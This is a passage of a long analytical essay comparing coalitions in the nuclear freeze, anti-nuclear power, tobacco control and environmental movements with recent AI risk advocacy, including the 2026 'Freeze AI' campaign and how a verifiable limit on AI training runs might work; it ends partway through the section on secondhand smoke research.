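# Lessons for AI safety from coalitions in nuclear, environmental and public-health movements

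## What movement coalitions are, and the campaigns compared here

A movement coalition is a group of organizations that coordinate on a shared goal while each keeps its own identity, members and money. Campaigners against nuclear weapons, nuclear power, tobacco and pollution all built such coalitions in the second half of the twentieth century, and some won laws and treaties through them. People who worry about severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including humans losing control of the systems they build, now study those campaigns for methods they could use. AI risk advocacy is the organized effort to make governments or companies reduce such risks.

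A frame is the way a campaign describes a problem, its cause, its victims and the remedy. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017), a review of the sociological research, gives an example from the American campaign for women's suffrage. Suffrage groups and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which fought alcohol, at first kept apart because they disagreed about the proper roles of men and women. Then the suffragists, still demanding the vote, began to argue that women would bring special knowledge to politics, and the two sides started to work together.

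The radical flank effect is the change, for better or worse, that a more extreme group causes in support for moderate groups with the same cause. In 2021 a British group, Insulate Britain, blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic. But *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest, credit the blockades with raising the profile of insulation so much that moderate groups went on to win policy changes. Gas prices in Britain also rose sharply that winter, which gave ministers facing angry bill payers another reason to consider insulation. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the movement, so Insulate Britain's impact excludes any change that high gas prices would have brought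 anyway.

### Why coalitions form, last and win

Van Dyke and Amos group the causes of coalition formation into five categories: social ties, the structure of the organizations, shared ideology and identity, the political environment, and resources. Social ties matter a great deal. The personal connections of five activists, together with earlier joint campaigns, explain which organizations joined Win Without War, an American coalition against the Iraq war. Without such connections, groups that seem like natural allies may never work together. Feminist groups in Berlin sat out a strike by day care workers because they had other priorities and none of their members knew the strikers well enough to argue for supporting them. *Coalition work among environmental groups*, which surveyed environmental leaders, similarly found that groups whose professional leaders had ties to other organizations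 were more likely to join coalitions.

*Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement* (Staggenborg 1986) examines when American abortion-rights organizations worked together. As Van Dyke and Amos report her findings, the organizations formed coalitions when they stood to lose something, such as public money for poor women's abortions, and when they saw an opportunity, such as states cutting back their anti-abortion laws. Staggenborg's explanation is financial. Joint work takes staff time and money, and when money is short, each organization looks after itself and competes with the others for donors. A threat or a real chance of winning makes supporters give more, which eases the competition when the organizations have an urgent reason to work together.

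If Staggenborg is right, a coalition should weaken when the threat that united it goes away, and some have. An American antiwar coalition dissolved once Democrats won the White House, because many of its members had seen Republican leaders as the problem. Other coalitions fail because they lose resources. Unions and environmental groups in Wisconsin ran a joint network for ten years, relying largely on staff and communications that the unions supplied, and it collapsed as that support shrank and old disagreements came up again. Coalitions can also suffer when an issue's salience changes, meaning the weight people give it compared with other issues. Feminists for Life, a group opposed to abortion, had worked with mainstream feminist organizations against domestic violence. After the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Roe v. Wade*, abortion moved to the center of feminist politics and the group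 struggled to find partners, though its own position on abortion was not new.

Sociologists have mostly held that coalition partners need to agree on a lot, and Van Dyke and Amos treat compatible ideology as close to essential. Their best counterexample is the American clean food campaign of the late nineteenth century. Farmers joined it because they feared big business in the East. Temperance women believed that impure food led to diseased appetites and drinking, and the National Consumers' League appealed to women as protectors of the household. These groups acted together on food adulteration without settling on one reason, and the historical sociologist Jeffrey Haydu argues that the variety made the coalition broader. Van Dyke and Amos reconcile these findings by arguing that loose, occasional alliances can tolerate disagreement, while partners who meet every week and plan events together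 need to agree more closely. That seems sensible, but it comes from comparing many small studies, and nobody has tested it directly.

Van Dyke and Amos concede that the evidence on whether coalitions win is thinner. Paul Almeida compared campaigns against market reforms in five Latin American countries and found more success where activists had formed broad coalitions. But broad coalitions may form most easily around causes that are already popular, in which case breadth may be as much a result of a campaign's good prospects as a cause of its success. Building a broad coalition can also require compromise. The Ogoni people of the Niger Delta won the support of Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International, but to get it they played down their main goal, indigenous rights and autonomy, and talked about pollution and economic exploitation instead.

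### Four families of movements

The movement against nuclear weapons first opposed bomb tests and later the building and stationing of new weapons. It peaked from the late 1950s to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and again in the early 1980s, when Americans campaigned to freeze the arms race and Western Europeans marched against new American missiles in their countries. It included pacifists, scientists, physicians, churches and women's groups, and in Europe parts of the labor movement.

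Opposition to nuclear power was more local, at least at first. Farmers, winegrowers and fishermen who did not want a reactor nearby allied with students, environmentalists and a few dissident engineers. Protests grew in the mid-1970s and again after the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986.

The tobacco control movement rarely drew crowds. Its members opposed smoking and cigarette companies, mainly through medical evidence, local ordinances, lawsuits and taxes. They included the large American health charities, doctors, small nonsmokers' rights groups, and eventually state attorneys general and foundations. The movement had no single high point. One could date it from the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health to the World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco treaty, and the campaigners made most of their gains in the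 second half of that period.

The environmental movement opposed air and water pollution, pesticides and the loss of wild land. In the United States it joined old conservation societies such as the Sierra Club with new organizations of lawyers and scientists, supported by students and suburban families. It peaked around the first Earth Day in April 1970 and the federal laws of the next few years. Its largest branch today campaigns against climate change.

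These families overlap. Greenpeace began in 1971 with a voyage to protest an American nuclear test and later became an environmental organization, and the Union of Concerned Scientists worked on both missiles and reactors. The four families therefore provide fewer than four independent tests of any lesson.

### AI risk advocacy since 2023

AI risk advocacy is much younger. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement, but it did not commit them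 to any specific action, and their companies did not pause training.

For the next two years most advocates played what Transformer calls an "inside game", taking safety jobs at the companies, advising governments and writing for think tanks. Their work led to President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, a British government institute that tests new models, and transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Trump administration later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to dilute and delay its act. In June 2025 Social Change Lab's researchers wrote in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that there was still no movement holding AI to account. They thought people were more infatuated with chatbots than afraid of them, and that no disaster had yet alarmed the public.

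Other advocates had meanwhile turned to the public. PauseAI wants a pause in the development of the most advanced systems. It welcomes anyone who supports a pause, whatever their reason, and forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI opposes superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities in all areas. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to demand that Google stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to stop. Four months later a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause that all other companies joined. "I think so," he replied. Trazzi counts the strike as a success, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, but Hassabis might have given the same answer without it.

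Trazzi later founded Stop the AI Race, which brought about 200 people to the San Francisco offices of AI companies on March 21, 2026. Earlier American protests about AI safety had drawn closer to 25. The line between insiders and the public is blurry even here. Trazzi told Understanding AI that he had not tried for the largest possible crowd and wanted a demand that employees of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, could support. In July, hundreds marched past three companies' offices in the city, according to Hunter's *Photos* (2026) for the local news site Mission Local. By November the demand had grown into a treaty between the United States and China to ban superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organization, had published a draft international agreement in May, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. About 150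 people marched for a treaty in San Francisco on November 14, with parallel rallies in some twenty cities, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. The crowds are bigger than in 2025, but they did not grow steadily through 2026.

Newer groups have broader membership. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions founded Irreplaceable in August 2026 to campaign for a freeze on AI development, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). The Pro-Human AI Coalition, whose founders include a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, claims more than fifty member organizations. It asks for AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair", a goal few would oppose.

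Advocates disagree about whether such a broad coalition is wise. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks the climate movement held together because its many parts agreed on one goal, and that AI groups might find theirs if they met regularly. The writer Anton Leicht expects a mass movement to be taken over by people with unworkable proposals. A march in London on February 28, organized by PauseAI and a left-wing group, Pull the Plug, gave his view some support. One participant who fears human extinction complained afterwards of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". People who oppose a data center in their neighborhood often object to its water use, which many AI safety advocates think is greatly exaggerated. The clean food campaigners also had different reasons, but they all opposed adulterated food, whereas AI's critics often disagree about what should be done as well as why.

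Money has lately gone more to elections than to marches. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million in spending on the 2026 midterms by AI-focused super PACs (committees that may spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates), of which $44.4 million came from the side that wants more regulation. Anthropic, which protesters picket, gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind one of the two main safety networks. Grassroots groups are badly short of funds, according to *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), though Gates founded one such group. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, blames low salience, since large majorities think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet consider it extremely important. The NBC exit poll that Gage cites, in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers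 a crucial or major factor in their vote, doesn't clearly contradict this, because the question didn't separate concern about local data centers from concern about human survival.

### Why lessons are hard to draw

Two of the election groups in Gage's count set out to make AI-industry money a political liability. Together they targeted ten candidates, all of whom lost. Most were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Historians of older movements face the same problem and two others.

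One is selection, because activists choose their precedents from among the winners. Trazzi took the idea of a hunger strike from Gandhi. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, points to the British abolitionists and told Transformer that they changed the public's mind "very quickly". But twenty years passed between their first committee and the end of the slave trade, and about thirty more before slavery itself ended. Few activists, if any, model a campaign on the worldwide protests of February 2003 against the invasion of Iraq, which were enormous and brought together a very wide range of organizations. The invasion began the following month. If winners and losers alike had broad alliances and simple slogans, studying only the winners will make those features look like the cause of victory. Almeida's comparison is better because it includes campaigns that did badly, but it covers only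 five countries and one kind of issue.

The other is that participants write much of a movement's history and tend to emphasize their own part in it. On Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page, organizers write that a million people filled Central Park in June 1982 and that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". The order of events is right, but the page gives no evidence that the rally caused the change. Officials' memoirs can err in the opposite direction, since few negotiators want to admit that a protest influenced them.

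The decline in American nuclear construction had several causes that are hard to separate. Utilities ordered around forty reactors in 1973 but only a handful in 1975, and they finished none of those ordered from 1974 to the end of the decade. Opponents of nuclear power can fairly call that a victory, since their lawsuits and interventions in licensing hearings slowed construction. But the 1973 oil shock had also pushed up the price of electricity, and growth in demand fell from roughly 7 percent a year to less than half of that, so utilities no longer needed the plants. They dropped coal plants in the same period. Reactor orders had nearly stopped two years before the campaign's most famous protest, when police arrested some 1,400 people at the Seabrook reactor site in New Hampshire.

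It may be impossible to say what share of the collapse belongs to each cause, because the causes can add to each other's effects. Suppose a utility has borrowed $1 billion for a half-built reactor and objectors delay it by a year. The delay costs $50 million at 5 percent interest and $150 million at 15 percent. At the higher rate, removing the objectors would save the utility $150 million, while lowering the rate to 5 percent would save it $100 million. These savings add up to more than the $150 million cost because the high rate makes the delay more expensive. An activist can therefore correctly attribute the full $150 million to the objectors, and an economist can correctly attribute two thirds of it to high interest rates, because each is asking what the utility would have saved without that one cause.

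## The nuclear freeze campaign and the single demand

The Central Park march that Irreplaceable's organizers cite was the high point of the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, an American movement of the early 1980s. Its only demand was that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Nearly three quarters of Americans agreed, but the two governments never negotiated a freeze, and historians still disagree about how much the campaign changed. Opponents of AI development began to copy the campaign in 2026.

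### Why the demand was mutual

Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher, had been giving talks to peace groups since 1975. According to Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she thought these groups needed more unity and goals they could reach. In mid-1979 she suggested two goals, a nuclear freeze and nonintervention abroad. By December, when she addressed Mobilization for Survival, a large antinuclear organization, she had dropped nonintervention. Several of the groups behind Mobilization, including the Quakers' American Friends Service Committee, already wanted the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons unilaterally. Forsberg told them that if they asked the same of both superpowers, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you."

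The change answered the most obvious objection to an American moratorium, which was that Moscow might pull ahead. People who distrusted the Soviet government could support a halt that bound both sides. In April 1980 Forsberg's institute and three peace groups published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which covered all nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. She chose such a broad demand because, she wrote, most people avoid campaigns against a single weapon, which involve "technical and quantitative arguments" and one-sided measures (quoted in Lovely 2026, *Freeze AI!*). Anyone who campaigns against one missile has to explain why it is worse than the others.

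Her proposal depended on one technical claim, that the two arsenals were roughly equal. If they were, both sides could stop without either falling behind, and negotiators could go on to deep cuts. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, notes that the Soviet Union led in land-based missiles and the United States in weapons at sea and in the air. Opponents could argue that a freeze would lock in Soviet superiority by citing only the land-based missiles, as President Ronald Reagan later did.

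### Four stages, out of order

Forsberg and George Sommaripa, a peace activist, drew up a strategy for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would win over peace organizations, then major interest groups, then the general public through a large education effort, and only then take the freeze into electoral politics. This order made sense because candidates in 1984 would hear about the freeze from voters whose churches and unions had already endorsed it.

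Supporters in western Massachusetts went ahead and put a freeze resolution on the November 1980 ballot, to the dismay of the movement's leaders. Randy Kehler, a draft resister during the Vietnam War, and other local activists then had to make sure it passed. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. According to Lovely, 59 percent of voters approved it, in districts that Reagan carried, so presumably many people voted for both Reagan and the freeze.

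The campaign held its first national conference in March 1981. Pacifists and longtime critics of the military led it, but they aimed their strategy at the political mainstream. They made Kehler national coordinator, turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and set up headquarters in St. Louis. By mid-1982 the campaign was active in three quarters of the country's congressional districts.

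Most of the figures that people still quote about the freeze campaign come from 1982. In March, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. On June 12, nearly a million people rallied in New York, the largest political rally in American history up to then. In the fall, ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties voted on freeze measures, which passed in nine of the states and in all but three of the other places. About a third of the American electorate could vote on them. Five polls in 1983 found on average 72 percent in favor and 20 percent against, nearly the same as in 1982.

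According to Wittner, every major American religious body except the fundamentalist denominations supported the freeze, including the Catholic Church, the Methodists, the Episcopalians and the Synagogue Council of America. Twenty-five national unions and the AFL-CIO, the main labor federation, also supported it, though American labor had been rather hawkish during the Cold War. Nurses, school administrators and the US Conference of Mayors endorsed it, while physicians' and scientists' groups separately taught the public what a nuclear war would do. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and at least one legislative chamber in each of 23 states had also endorsed the freeze.

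In an April 1982 poll by NBC News and the Associated Press, 74 percent favored a mutual freeze, but 56 percent had not formed an opinion of Reagan's own disarmament policies. Peterson takes this to mean that support for the freeze was wide but not necessarily deep, so the issue may not have been a priority for many supporters. Some of the June 12 marchers, and some of the voters that fall, were probably objecting to Reagan's budget as much as to nuclear weapons. The marchers' slogan was "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", and the country was in a recession. Unemployment rose from 7.2 percent in December 1980 to 10.8 percent two years later, while Reagan planned to raise defense spending from $162 billion to $343 billion by 1986 and cut social programs.

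### Quarrels behind the slogan

A frame dispute is a disagreement within a movement over how to describe a problem or its remedy. The sociologist Robert Benford, who had done fieldwork among disarmament activists in Texas, identified three kinds in his 1993 article *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement*. Activists disagreed about what caused the danger, what to do about it, and how to present their case so that outsiders would respond. He found these disputes throughout the movement and thought they could help groups as well as damage them.

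All three kinds are visible in the freeze campaign. Forsberg treated the arms race itself as the problem. Many pacifists saw it as a symptom of American militarism, and for them the nonintervention goal she dropped was a large part of the purpose. The campaign also had trouble agreeing on a remedy with its allies abroad. Western European activists wanted to keep out the American missiles that NATO planned to station in their countries from late 1983. A mutual freeze would have stopped those missiles but left in place the Soviet SS-20s already aimed at Western Europe, which NATO's plan was a response to. The choice of St. Louis was about presentation, and the people who made it were well to the left of the audience they wanted to reach.

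With a single demand, groups could ask for the same thing while keeping their own accounts of the danger, much as the clean food campaigners had done with adulterated food. The weakness of the national organization also helped. The St. Louis office called itself a clearinghouse, and its organizers cared a good deal about being nonhierarchical. Peterson blames this looseness for leaving the movement without a clear leader who could answer the president. He's probably right, but bishops and draft resisters might not have joined an organization with a tighter chain of command.

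### Reagan's counter-campaign

White House officials saw the freeze as a serious threat to Reagan's defense budget and to his reelection. Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, ran a group drawn from the Defense and State Departments, the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the US Information Agency, and told its members to travel the country and speak against the freeze. They had trouble agreeing on a message. In mid-March 1982 Reagan told Oklahoma legislators that a freeze didn't go far enough, because he wanted reductions. Two weeks later he told reporters that it would cement Soviet superiority.

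Peterson found in the archives that Reagan's aides settled on abortion and school prayer as wedge issues, separate controversies raised to divide a coalition. On both, many religious supporters of the freeze agreed with Reagan rather than with the movement's secular organizers. After Republicans lost seven percent of the Catholic vote between 1980 and the 1982 midterm elections, the aides turned their attention to the Catholic bishops. A December memo proposed using abortion to "take the offensive away from them", and insiders called the issue a "public relations goldmine". Red Cavaney, an official who dealt with outside groups, wanted to enlist evangelical Protestants as a counterweight, assuming that nearly all of them already supported the president.

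On March 8, 1983, Reagan addressed the National Association of Evangelicals in Florida. He spoke at length about abortion and school prayer, then asked his listeners not to support the freeze and not to ignore the aggression of an "evil empire". Evangelicals still favored a freeze by about three to one, the same margin as other Americans, according to a poll that the Washington Post reported that July. The Catholic bishops also held their position. In May they voted to call for a "halt" to new nuclear weapons, rejecting a draft in which a committee had softened the word to "curb". The real purpose of raising abortion and school prayer was to win votes from people who supported the freeze, and it may have done so in 1984, but I know of no poll that shows this.

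Reagan also claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign. Asked for evidence in November 1982, he cited articles in Reader's Digest and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman replied that FBI and CIA officials had no evidence of Soviet direction, and an FBI report released in March 1983 confirmed this. Reagan went on to say that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was the first to propose a freeze, in 1981, but Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, had proposed one in 1979. The charge of foreign involvement seems to have had little effect on public opinion, since support for the freeze in the polls was the same in 1983 as in 1982.

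Reagan had mostly answered the freeze campaign by telling frightened people that their remedy was bad, but his last answer was to offer one of his own. On March 23, 1983, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a space-based shield against Soviet missiles. Peterson believes that Reagan proposed it partly because of the freeze.

### The votes in Congress

Hatfield and Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced a freeze resolution in March 1982, two years before the campaign had planned to enter national politics. In August the House of Representatives rejected its own version, 204 to 202, in favor of a substitute that endorsed Reagan's approach to arms talks. That fall 26 Republicans and conservative Southern Democrats who tended to side with Reagan lost their seats. On May 4, 1983, the new House passed a freeze resolution, 278 to 149.

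By then opponents had amended it heavily. The most damaging amendment, from Georgia Democrat Elliott Levitas, would cancel a freeze if the two countries did not agree on reductions within a reasonable period. Even without that amendment, the House was only asking Reagan to negotiate something he had said he opposed. The Republican-controlled Senate set its version aside in October by 58 votes to 40.

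Three weeks after passing the freeze, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a freeze would have prohibited. The two majorities add up to 517, and the House has 435 members, so at least 82 representatives must have voted for both. They weren't necessarily being dishonest, since a mutual freeze committed the United States to nothing until Moscow signed, and in the meantime a member could argue that new missiles would push the Soviets to negotiate. The word "mutual" made the campaign popular with cautious voters, but it also let politicians support the freeze without giving anything up. Demis Hassabis's conditional support for an AI pause has likewise required Google DeepMind to give up nothing.

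### Whether the campaign succeeded

Wittner thinks the freeze campaign influenced nuclear policy. In April 1982, soon after Senators Kennedy and Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told protesters, "I'm with you." In the fall of 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if things got "hotter and hotter" and arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, said his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organizations, physicians and scientists. By the early 1990s, Wittner writes, both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons, as Forsberg had asked.

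Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. Reagan's language changed at the right time, and he addressed the protesters directly, so the campaign very likely contributed to the change. The remark to Shultz is harder to interpret. Wittner takes "hotter" to refer to the protests, but relations with Moscow were also terrible that fall, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Gorbachev was speaking to an American newspaper and had reasons to flatter its readers. In the early 1990s, the Soviet Union was bankrupt and then ceased to exist, so it would have stopped building missiles with or without an American peace movement.

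Peterson complains that Wittner gives the movement too much credit and overlooks its failure to influence policy in Reagan's second term. He notes that Reagan had favored abolishing atomic weapons as early as 1945, so the protests aren't needed to explain his later offers. I find this only half convincing, because Reagan had held that hope through years of opposing every arms treaty his predecessors negotiated, and something made him act on it. Peterson's own account also describes a large effect on policy, though not one any activist wanted. If the Strategic Defense Initiative was partly a response to the freeze campaign, then the campaign helped bring about a very expensive weapons program.

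Two political scientists take positions in between. David Meyer, in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), describes a movement that established politicians absorbed. Members of Congress took up a diluted version of its demand, the administration returned to arms talks and softened its language, and the public worried less. Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), asks the narrower question of whether protest makes presidents more willing to start negotiations, and concludes that it can. Reagan's talks on long-range weapons opened in June 1982, the month of the march. Knopf's claim is the easiest to defend, since it concerns a decision Reagan made while the movement was strong. The treaties came after the campaign had faded and several other things had changed, above all the leadership in Moscow.

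### The campaign to freeze AI

Lovely, writing in The Nation in September 2026, wants opponents of the AI companies to follow the example of the nuclear freeze campaign. He admires its simple and ambitious demand, its appeal across parties and its improbable alliance of retired admirals, pacifists, unions and budget hawks. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* describes an AI coalition that took a different approach. In March, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union and several faith groups signed a joint declaration of 34 principles.

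Irreplaceable started with three demands: "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". Within weeks its organizers were collecting signatures under the words "Freeze AI Now". Like Forsberg and Sommaripa, they have a schedule. In *Our Plan*, they intend to build a base in 2026, convene a coalition in 2027, press candidates in 2028, win federal legislation in 2029 and have binding rules in place by January 1, 2030. I think one difference from Forsberg's order is important. She wrote the demand and then asked organizations to endorse it, whereas Irreplaceable's coalition is supposed to work out "a shared federal agenda" in its second year, after millions of people have joined.

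The difference was already visible at the national walkout on October 20. Irreplaceable had listed 18 partner groups for it and later 22, including National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the youth climate group Sunrise Movement. Organizers told reporters that the freeze should last until the public had more say over AI, a share of its economic benefits and stronger safety protections. Local groups emphasized different issues. Students at Florida A&M University concentrated on surveillance, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reports that an organizer in Denver wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centers. The president of the Massachusetts teachers' union brought a slogan about screens in schools to the Boston rally, according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms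 to State House* (2026). Fox 5 DC got the demand wrong in its headline, *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze*.

The nuclear freeze campaign also varied from place to place, and nurses and mayors surely had their own reasons for backing it. But everyone could tell what would count as a freeze, because a country either tested a missile or it didn't. It's much harder to tell when the public has enough say over AI, or a big enough share of the money it makes.

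Turnout was small. Protests took place in about 50 cities and campuses, roughly half the number of colleges that Irreplaceable had hoped for. KQED reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reported "dozens" at a state college north of New York City. Nobody seems to have published a national total. These protests are better compared with November 1980, when the freeze won votes in 59 towns, than with June 1982, when a million people marched. The 1982 march came more than two years after Forsberg published her "Call", while Irreplaceable was not yet two months old. AI's critics also won local votes in 2026. *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) mentions 40 moratoriums on data centers that passed on election day. Those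 votes stop construction in particular places but leave companies free to train models elsewhere.

In November Irreplaceable's education fund, Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed a lawsuit in San Francisco. Common Dreams reports that they accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI of creating a public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that endangers the community, by developing systems that the companies themselves describe as potentially catastrophic. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop all five from developing and releasing new models. Because all five companies are American, a victory would produce the kind of one-sided moratorium that Forsberg talked the peace groups out of in 1979. Two days after the filing, people marched in San Francisco for a treaty between the United States and China. Their demand was closer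 to her idea, though they didn't use "freeze" as their slogan.

On November 30 the news site Semafor reported on a group's new campaign to freeze AI development, modeled on the nuclear freeze. Rothman (2026) replied the next day in the conservative magazine National Review with *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*. He quoted the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had called the nuclear freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Critics in the 1980s had a serious point. A freeze would have left both countries with enough warheads to destroy each other, and would have stopped them from replacing vulnerable weapons with ones less likely to provoke an attack. The same objection applies to AI insofar as newer models are safer than older ones. Otherwise it is weaker, because most people who fear human extinction from AI fear systems that nobody has built yet. If they are right,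 a freeze now would come before the dangerous systems exist.

The charge of Soviet influence has a modern counterpart. *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, published by the cryptocurrency news site Protos, points out that the Irreplaceable campaign does not name its donors, offers organizers $2,000 a week, and employs a strategist who also works for the Center for AI Safety. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that finances much AI safety work. Unlike Reagan, Protos has some facts to support its charge, and the campaign could answer most of it by publishing a list of donors. A shared employee doesn't show that anyone else controls the campaign, and the students who walked out over surveillance weren't following the Center's priorities.

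### What a mutual and verifiable AI freeze would mean

Kennedy and Hatfield had asked for a "mutual and verifiable" freeze. In 1982 each government could check the other mainly from a distance, using satellites to photograph new missile silos, radar to track test flights and seismographs to detect underground explosions. Factories were harder to watch. But a complete halt is easier to police than a numerical limit, because a single new missile is a violation and observers don't need to count the rest.

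The closest AI equivalent of a missile test is a large training run, the months of computation that produce a new model. Suppose the two governments banned runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report to the government. A good AI chip of that period could perform about 10^15 operations per second in theory and perhaps a third of that in practice. At the lower rate, a run at the limit would take one chip 3 × 10^11 seconds, or about 3.5 million days. Finishing in 100 days would require some 35,000 chips. With their cooling, they would draw around 50 megawatts, as much electricity as a small city uses, so the building that housed them would be hard to hide.

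What happens inside a data center is easier to hide. A missile silo has only one use, but a company can use the same chips to train a model or to answer its customers' questions, and satellite images don't show which. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a way to check. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were working on, developers would keep logs that inspectors could compare with those records, and governments would track who bought the chips. Each step needs the cooperation of the country under inspection, which satellite monitoring in 1982 did not.

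The limit would also go out of date. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a legal run could do what takes eight times the computation today. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and it would eventually apply to university laboratories. They would also have to decide whether a freeze covers further training of a finished model, which takes less computation but can still make the model much more capable. "Freeze AI" leaves all of this open, as a campaign slogan probably should, though Forsberg's "Call" left fewer questions open.

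A mutual freeze would be harder to apply to AI. Forsberg could appeal to rough equality between two governments that owned nearly all the world's warheads. Frontier AI belongs mostly to companies, so Washington and Beijing would each have to restrain their own firms and let foreigners check that they had. A country that believed it was behind would have less reason to sign than the Soviet Union had, because it would expect a freeze to preserve its disadvantage.

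American critics of AI don't even agree that China should be a partner. The conservative-led group Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" in October, and *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes a platform built around those measures. Controls on chip exports might give Washington something to trade in a negotiation, but they also give China a reason to make its own chips. Inspectors who rely on sales records would miss those chips unless Beijing opened its factories.

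## Secondhand smoke and the change in who was seen as the victim

City councils can decide where people may smoke, whereas the town meetings that endorsed a nuclear freeze had no control over missile production. Campaigners against cigarettes won many of their laws in city councils, but they needed a new argument to do it. After the Surgeon General's 1964 report, health groups told smokers that cigarettes would kill them. Cigarette companies replied that adults who knew the risks were free to take them, and from 1966 they could point to the warning on every pack. That reply didn't apply to nonsmokers, who breathed secondhand smoke from other people's cigarettes without having chosen to smoke. Over the next two decades, nonsmokers became the victims campaigners could cite most effectively.

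### Nonsmokers organize

In 1971 Clara Gouin, a housewife in College Park, Maryland, founded the Group Against Smokers' Pollution (GASP). Her father had died of lung cancer, and smoke made her young daughter ill. She handed out buttons that read "Nonsmokers have rights too", and the local tuberculosis association mailed her newsletter to its counterparts around the country. By the mid-1970s, volunteers had formed dozens of GASP chapters.

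In 1973, after a campaign by the ornithologist Betty Carnes, Arizona became the first state to restrict smoking in several kinds of public place for the sake of nonsmokers. Its law covered elevators, libraries, theaters and buses. Minnesota's Clean Indoor Air Act of 1975 went further, banning smoking in most public places and offices except in areas the owner had set aside for it. The next year Donna Shimp, a secretary allergic to smoke, sued New Jersey Bell for a smoke-free office and won. The judge noted that the company already forbade smoking around its telephone switching equipment.

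Nobody had yet shown that secondhand smoke killed anyone. The Surgeon General's 1972 report, the first to discuss the subject, mostly described discomfort and possible danger to people who already had heart or lung disease. The companies took the new groups seriously anyway. In 1978 a Roper Organization poll for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, found that nearly six in ten Americans believed smoking endangered nonsmokers. Roper's analysts wrote that what a smoker did to himself might be his own business, but what he did to a nonsmoker was another matter. They called this "the most dangerous development to the viability of the tobacco industry" so far, and advised the Institute to find and publicize medical evidence that secondhand smoke was harmless.

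### The evidence on lung cancer

The first large study came from Japan. Takeshi Hirayama, an epidemiologist, followed 91,540 nonsmoking wives for 14 years and compared their lung cancer deaths by how much their husbands smoked. In his 1981 article in the British Medical Journal, wives whose husbands smoked up to 19 cigarettes a day, or had quit, died of lung cancer 1.6 times as often as the wives of nonsmokers. Wives of men who smoked 20 or more a day died of it 2.1 times as often. The risk to any one wife was still low, since 174 of the women died of lung cancer, about two in a thousand. Having a husband who smoked heavily therefore added roughly one death per thousand wives over the 14 years.

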